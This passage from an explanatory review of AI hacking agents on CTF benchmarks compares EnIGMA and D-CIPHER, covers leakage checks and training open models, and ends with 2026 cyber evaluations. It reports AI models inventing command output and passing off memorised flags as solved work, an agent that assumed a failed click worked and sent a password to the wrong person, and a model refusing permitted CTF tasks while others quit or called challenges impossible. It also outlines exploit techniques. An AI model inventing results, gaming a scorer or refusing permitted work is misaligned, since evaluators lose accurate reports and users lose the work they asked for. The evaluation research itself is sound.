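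The 11 binary exploitation challenges are especially relevant to EnIGMA's tools because this was the only category where the tools had seemed to make a difference with Claude. One of the challenges, "unlimited_subway", is a buffer overflow. The program checks a secret value, called a canary, for signs of tampering. The attacker has to read the canary from memory one byte at a time, then write it back intact during the overflow. This takes many exchanges with the program, but they all follow the same pattern, so a script can handle them without an open session.

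The auto-prompter caused D-CIPHER to fail this challenge by writing a useless prompt without examining the program. Udeshi and colleagues looked at four more binary exploitation challenges that D-CIPHER solved only without the auto-prompter. In one, misleading encoded text led the auto-prompter to focus on the wrong variables. In another, "bigboy", the auto-prompter analysed the program correctly and described the attack in detail, but the planner still failed. Chance may explain that failure, and it probably explains some of the gap between 38 and 44.

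D-CIPHER's lead over EnIGMA is also partly due to different conditions. It used the October version of Claude and looser scoring. Udeshi and colleagues counted a challenge as solved if the correct flag appeared anywhere in the agents' conversations, even if the planner never submitted it. They argue that the planner can miss a flag that an executor has found, and that a long flag is unlikely to appear by chance. That is reasonable, but an agent that prints a flag without recognising it hasn't quite solved the challenge. They don't report how many of the 38 or 44 successes depended on this rule.

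With GPT-4 Turbo, D-CIPHER solved 13 NYU challenges and EnIGMA solved 14. D-CIPHER's advantage from using several agents therefore disappeared with the one model that had no later update. D-CIPHER wasted less money than EnIGMA on failures, partly because it gave up more readily. Including failed attempts, it spent about $11 per flag on the NYU set with Claude, compared with EnIGMA's $19, and about $9 with GPT-4o, compared with $28.

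Udeshi and colleagues also compared the logs of "collision_course" and "gibberish_check", which show that dividing the work can hurt or help. In "collision_course", where EnIGMA succeeded and D-CIPHER failed, D-CIPHER's planner delegated the work without first looking at the files. Each new executor then had to examine what the previous one had left, and errors arose. EnIGMA avoided this by keeping the whole problem in one conversation.

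In "gibberish_check", D-CIPHER succeeded with Claude because the planner passed each executor's findings to the next, until the last executor wrote a working attack and got the flag from the server. EnIGMA failed despite having a debugger. Two hand-picked examples aren't enough to show which design is better, but the interactive tools didn't decide the outcome in either.

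## Retests, leaked answers and later use, 2025 to 2026

EnIGMA's scores are meaningful only if the agent found its flags by working on the challenges. The team raised two problems. One is data leakage, or contamination, where the model's training data already contained a challenge or its solution. The other is "soliloquizing", the team's name for when a model makes up results for its commands instead of waiting for the real ones. NYU Tandon describes soliloquizing as a previously unknown phenomenon but gives no figures for how often it happened.

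### Remembered flags and invented results

An agent's model is supposed to stop after each command and wait for the result. But a language model works by continuing text, and here the text is a long series of alternating commands and results. If the model doesn't stop after a command, it may well invent the result. It may then keep writing commands and invented results until it submits a flag, without having run anything in the container.

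Such a flag will usually be wrong, because it is too long to guess, but it can be right if the model saw it in training. Players' published solutions, known as write-ups, often show the commands, their output and the flag. A model that has memorised a write-up can reproduce all three as if it were running the commands, and the scorer counts the challenge as solved because it only compares strings.

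A correct flag inside an invented result is strong evidence of leakage, unless the flag also appeared in the challenge description or in an earlier real result. Soliloquizing alone is weaker evidence, because a model might invent something easy to predict, such as a list of files, and then solve the challenge properly.

Agents also misjudge their surroundings outside security work. For *MIRAGE-Bench*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) collected moments from office, web and software tasks where agents tend to go wrong. They froze each conversation just before the decision, asked a model for its next action, and had a second model judge whether the action fitted what the agent had been shown. In one case, an agent tried to switch from a chat with Mike to a chat with Mark. The click failed, but the agent assumed it had worked and sent Mark's password to Mike.

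The June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet acted on something false or invented in 31% of these cases, and GPT-4o did so in 34%. These rates are high partly because the test consists of situations that trip agents up. The judging model agreed with human annotators only about three-quarters of the time. None of the tasks were CTFs, but *MIRAGE-Bench* describes agents that get no reply from a user, make one up and carry on, which is very close to soliloquizing. The paper suggests that training models as chatbots encourages this, because a chatbot is supposed to produce a plausible answer.

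Turtayev and colleagues looked for leakage in InterCode-CTF because their plain agent's results seemed suspiciously good. An agent running on GPT-3.5 Turbo had sometimes submitted flags from unrelated tasks when it got stuck. They therefore told an agent to submit flags without solving the tasks, with 12 turns for each, and it got nine right. Seven of the nine took only one or two turns, which they took as a sign that the tasks were straightforward. (Two of the seven are the same task, which the set contains twice.)

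In one ordinary run, the agent used a website address from a different task, which it presumably remembered from training, and returned that task's flag. Turtayev and colleagues concluded that the GPT models had probably seen some of the tasks, though they considered neither their own evidence nor the EnIGMA team's conclusive.

The nine flags would make little difference to their result. Even if the plain agent's 81 solved tasks included all nine of those tasks, it still solved 72 of the other 76. This check only catches flags that a model will state outright, so it would miss a model that had memorized how to solve a task but not the flag itself.

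### Five live competitions

One way to avoid leakage is to use unpublished challenges. In *CTFusion*, Lee, Bae and Yun (2026) entered EnIGMA and D-CIPHER in five online competitions in July and August 2025.

A separate account for each agent would fill the public scoreboard with extra teams, but if the agents shared an account, each would see which challenges the others had already solved. Lee and colleagues therefore put a program between the agents and the competition. It kept a separate record for each agent and passed on only the first correct flag for each challenge, checking later submissions itself.

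They ran both agents with three models, allowing up to three attempts at each challenge (pass@3) and about $3 per attempt. They also ran the same agents on 180 challenges from NYU CTF Bench. The table shows the number of challenges solved, calculated from their percentages. The live percentages fit a total of 176 challenges.

| Model | EnIGMA, live | D-CIPHER, live | EnIGMA, NYU | D-CIPHER, NYU |
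|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 17 | 9 | 35 | 26 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9 | 9 | 22 | 19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12 | 10 | 31 | 23 |
| Average | 7.2% | 5.3% | 16.3% | 12.6% |

EnIGMA led on both sets, whereas D-CIPHER had led on NYU CTF Bench in its developers' own tests with Claude. The live result is weak evidence for a new ranking, because EnIGMA led by 38 flags to 28 and eight of the ten extra flags came from runs with GPT-4.1. Lee and colleagues also couldn't repeat a competition after it ended, and they warn that their figures are point estimates. The NYU result is stronger evidence, because EnIGMA led by 20 flags and was ahead with all three models.

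But the reversal seems to be due more to D-CIPHER doing worse than to EnIGMA doing better. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, D-CIPHER solved 19.0% of NYU CTF Bench in its developers' tests but 10.6% in Lee and colleagues' tests, even with three attempts. EnIGMA's score with Claude fell only from 13.5% to 12.2%. D-CIPHER's developers counted flags that the agents never submitted, while Lee and colleagues required a submission. The two teams may also have used different versions of Claude.

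D-CIPHER may also have suited the new setup less well, since Lee and colleagues had to modify both agents to work with their server. On the NYU challenges, 39% of D-CIPHER's failed attempts ended because a program hung, compared with 21% of EnIGMA's. This happened, for example, when the agent opened a text editor that never returned control or ran a script that never finished. EnIGMA's blocked commands and interactive tools should prevent some of these hangs, so the difference could be a real benefit of its interface. It's less clear that the debugger helped. Only about a fifth of EnIGMA's lead on the NYU challenges came from binary exploitation, and the rest was spread over reverse engineering, cryptography and other categories.

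EnIGMA more often ran out of money, which ended 58% of its failed attempts.

Both agents did more than twice as well on the NYU challenges as in the live competitions. Leakage is an obvious possible cause, because the NYU challenges date from 2017 to 2023 and all three models' training data extends past 2023. The live challenges may also have been harder. Lee and colleagues compared the competitions using the weights that CTFtime, a website that tracks these events, assigns from participation, results and community votes. The live events averaged 39.6 and the NYU events 31.6. They call this a coarse measure and say they can't separate the effects of difficulty and leakage.

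Lee and colleagues also told D-CIPHER to ignore any prior knowledge of the challenge and rely on its own reasoning. On NYU CTF Bench, its score fell from 26 to 17 with GPT-4.1 and from 23 to 18 with Gemini. They read this as a sign of contamination. That's possible, but the instruction may also have reduced the models' use of ordinary security knowledge, and a model may not be able to distinguish recall from reasoning. In a separate test, web access nearly doubled D-CIPHER's score on NYU CTF Bench, partly because the agent found published answers.

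In most of the events with published rankings, the agents placed in the middle or lower against human teams. EnIGMA with GPT-4.1 would have placed 335th at UIUCTF, where 642 teams solved at least one challenge. At SekaiCTF it would have placed 651st out of 1,054, and none of the other five combinations of agent and model solved anything there. D-CIPHER with Claude did best, at 90th out of 375 in CubeCTF. Stronger models were available even in 2025, so the results are better evidence about the two agents than about what AI could do.

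### Broken challenges

Some of the NYU challenges were impossible to solve, even though their creators had checked them. Lee and colleagues found 26 that needed attention. Some lacked the files needed to start a server, and others pointed to addresses that no longer worked. Five could not be repaired because essential files were lost. Another five looked faulty but were as their creators intended, such as challenges with deliberate fake flags.

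Zhuo and colleagues had already checked the same set for *Cyber-Zero* in 2025 and marked eight challenges as unusable. Only four of the eight are on the later list, and Lee and colleagues repaired three of those four. Because the two teams disagreed about which challenges worked, small differences between published percentages are hard to interpret.

Zhuo and colleagues also dropped nine InterCode-CTF tasks, all among the 15 that Turtayev and colleagues had left out. They found one fault in Cybench, a wrong server name in a cryptography challenge. The fault came from the copy that the EnIGMA team had distributed, not the original benchmark, so EnIGMA may have been unable to solve that challenge in its own tests.

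A broken challenge counts as a failure for every agent. Without the eight challenges that Zhuo and colleagues marked as unusable, EnIGMA's best NYU score would rise only slightly, from 13.5% to 14.1%.

### EnIGMA+ and training open models

EnIGMA's 2024 results all came from commercial models. Zhuo and colleagues, who worked at Amazon, wanted to bring open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain, up to a similar level. They needed to test many models quickly, but EnIGMA took one to three days on about 300 challenges because it ran them one after another. Their version, EnIGMA+, gives each container its own network connection and runs the challenges in parallel, which takes less than five hours. It also replaces the $3 budget with the 40-turn limit.

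Training a model was harder, because few records of successful attempts existed to learn from and most old competitions have shut down their servers. Write-ups were plentiful, so Zhuo and colleagues used 6,188 of them. For each write-up, one copy of the model DeepSeek-V3 played a contestant who saw only the challenge. A second copy, which had the write-up and the flag, played the Linux terminal. It made up plausible output for every command and occasionally gave a hint if the player got stuck. The conversations imitated EnIGMA's interface, including commands such as `debug_start` and `connect_sendline`.

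Every result in these conversations is therefore invented. Unlike in the soliloquizing that concerned the EnIGMA team, the player waited for a separate model to answer, and that model knew how the real challenge had gone. Zhuo and colleagues kept only conversations that reached the correct flag and passed format checks. After removing the longest ones, they had 9,464.

Training on these records raised the score of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, from 71 flags (22.0%) to 108 (33.4%) across the three test sets. The share of runs in which the model got stuck, issuing the same command three times in a row, fell from 17% to 7%.

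The same team next built real environments for 658 archived challenges in *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025). A language model wrote the setup files, and 98% of the challenges passed automatic checks in all three runs. Agents then attempted the challenges in EnIGMA+, some with hints from write-ups, and produced 486 successful records for training. The table compares the results, all from single attempts in EnIGMA+.

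| Model | InterCode-CTF (91) | NYU CTF Bench (192) | Cybench (40) | All (323) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 65.9% | 4.7% | 5.0% | 22.0% |
| Trained on invented records | 82.4% | 13.5% | 17.5% | 33.4% |
| Trained on real records | 83.5% | 10.4% | 17.5% | 31.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7% | 16.7% | 25.0% | 37.2% |

The model trained on the 486 real records found only five fewer flags than the one trained on about twenty times as many invented records. Both came fairly close to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, though most of the flags they found were in the high-school set.

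Training on public write-ups could cause leakage. For *Cyber-Zero*, Zhuo and colleagues left out write-ups from every competition that the test sets draw on, and for CTF-Dojo they removed challenges that overlapped with the tests. These exclusions protect against new leakage but can't remove anything that was already in Qwen3's earlier training data.

Skill at repairing software didn't carry over to CTFs. SWE-agent-LM-32B, a Qwen2.5 model with extra training on software repair, scored 12.7% in EnIGMA+, while the version without that training scored 23.2%. New tools and prompts had adapted the SWE-agent framework to security, but adapting a model evidently takes training on security tasks.

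### The move to plainer scaffolds

While others built on EnIGMA, the SWE-agent team turned to mini-swe-agent, a simpler agent that uses only Bash. Yang and colleagues expect it to replace SWE-agent entirely. The "Bash Only" leaderboard for SWE-bench, a software-repair benchmark, runs every model in mini-swe-agent so that differences in score reflect the models and not the software around them.

Using the same scaffold for every model makes a comparison fairer, but models may still perform below their ability. The UK's AISI (now called the AI Security Institute) examined this in 6,390 transcripts of its own CTF tests. Nine models released between February 2024 and May 2025 each attempted 71 private challenges ten times. They had Bash, Python, a disassembler and a decompiler, but no special tools for interactive sessions. The newest models from two developers each solved 55% of the challenges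 at least once, two to four times as many as the models from early 2024.

The transcripts showed that some failures had little to do with hacking ability. One model refused to take part in at least 30% of its attempts. It often typed its refusal into the tool for submitting flags, which it used about 60,000 times in 710 attempts. Other models started work and then stopped, told the user what to do next, or announced that the challenge was impossible. A better prompt might have fixed some of these failures. AISI concluded that it couldn't say whether the refusing model could solve the challenges it never tried.

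A weak scaffold makes a model look less capable than it is, because refusals, hung programs and badly formatted commands all count as failures, while leakage makes it look more capable. There's no reason to expect these errors to cancel out, and you can't tell from a score how large either one is. Private challenges reduce leakage, and reading the transcripts can expose scaffold problems. AISI found no attempt so short that the model must have guessed the flag.

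### Cyber evaluation in 2026

Even a perfectly measured CTF score doesn't establish what a model could do to a real target. EnIGMA developer Meet Udeshi told NYU Tandon that CTFs are "not true cybersecurity problems" but are very good simulations. A CTF challenge, like the programs in Naptime's tests, always contains a weakness, and usually nobody is trying to stop the player. An attacker targeting a company network may have to find a way in, move between several machines and avoid being noticed, without knowing whether any of it will work.

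By 2026, evaluators were testing more of this directly. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. According to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, the model independently found and exploited previously unknown vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser. A CTF score can't measure this ability, because the organisers know the weakness in advance.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (2026) reports "continued improvement" on CTFs and significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. The journalist Tom Quinn reported that Mythos Preview could carry out attacks in several stages on vulnerable networks, finding and exploiting flaws much faster than a person. However, AISI couldn't determine whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems.

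Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* (June 2026) reviewed the public evidence, looking separately at finding vulnerabilities and exploiting them. Sceptics had pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of security benchmarks, and that its release had not led to a catastrophe. According to the wiki jc-aiwiki's summary, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in writing exploits and well ahead of GPT-5.5, but its gain in finding vulnerabilities was unclear. Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for securing important software with the model, had led to a jump in reported vulnerabilities, but spending on the search had jumped too.
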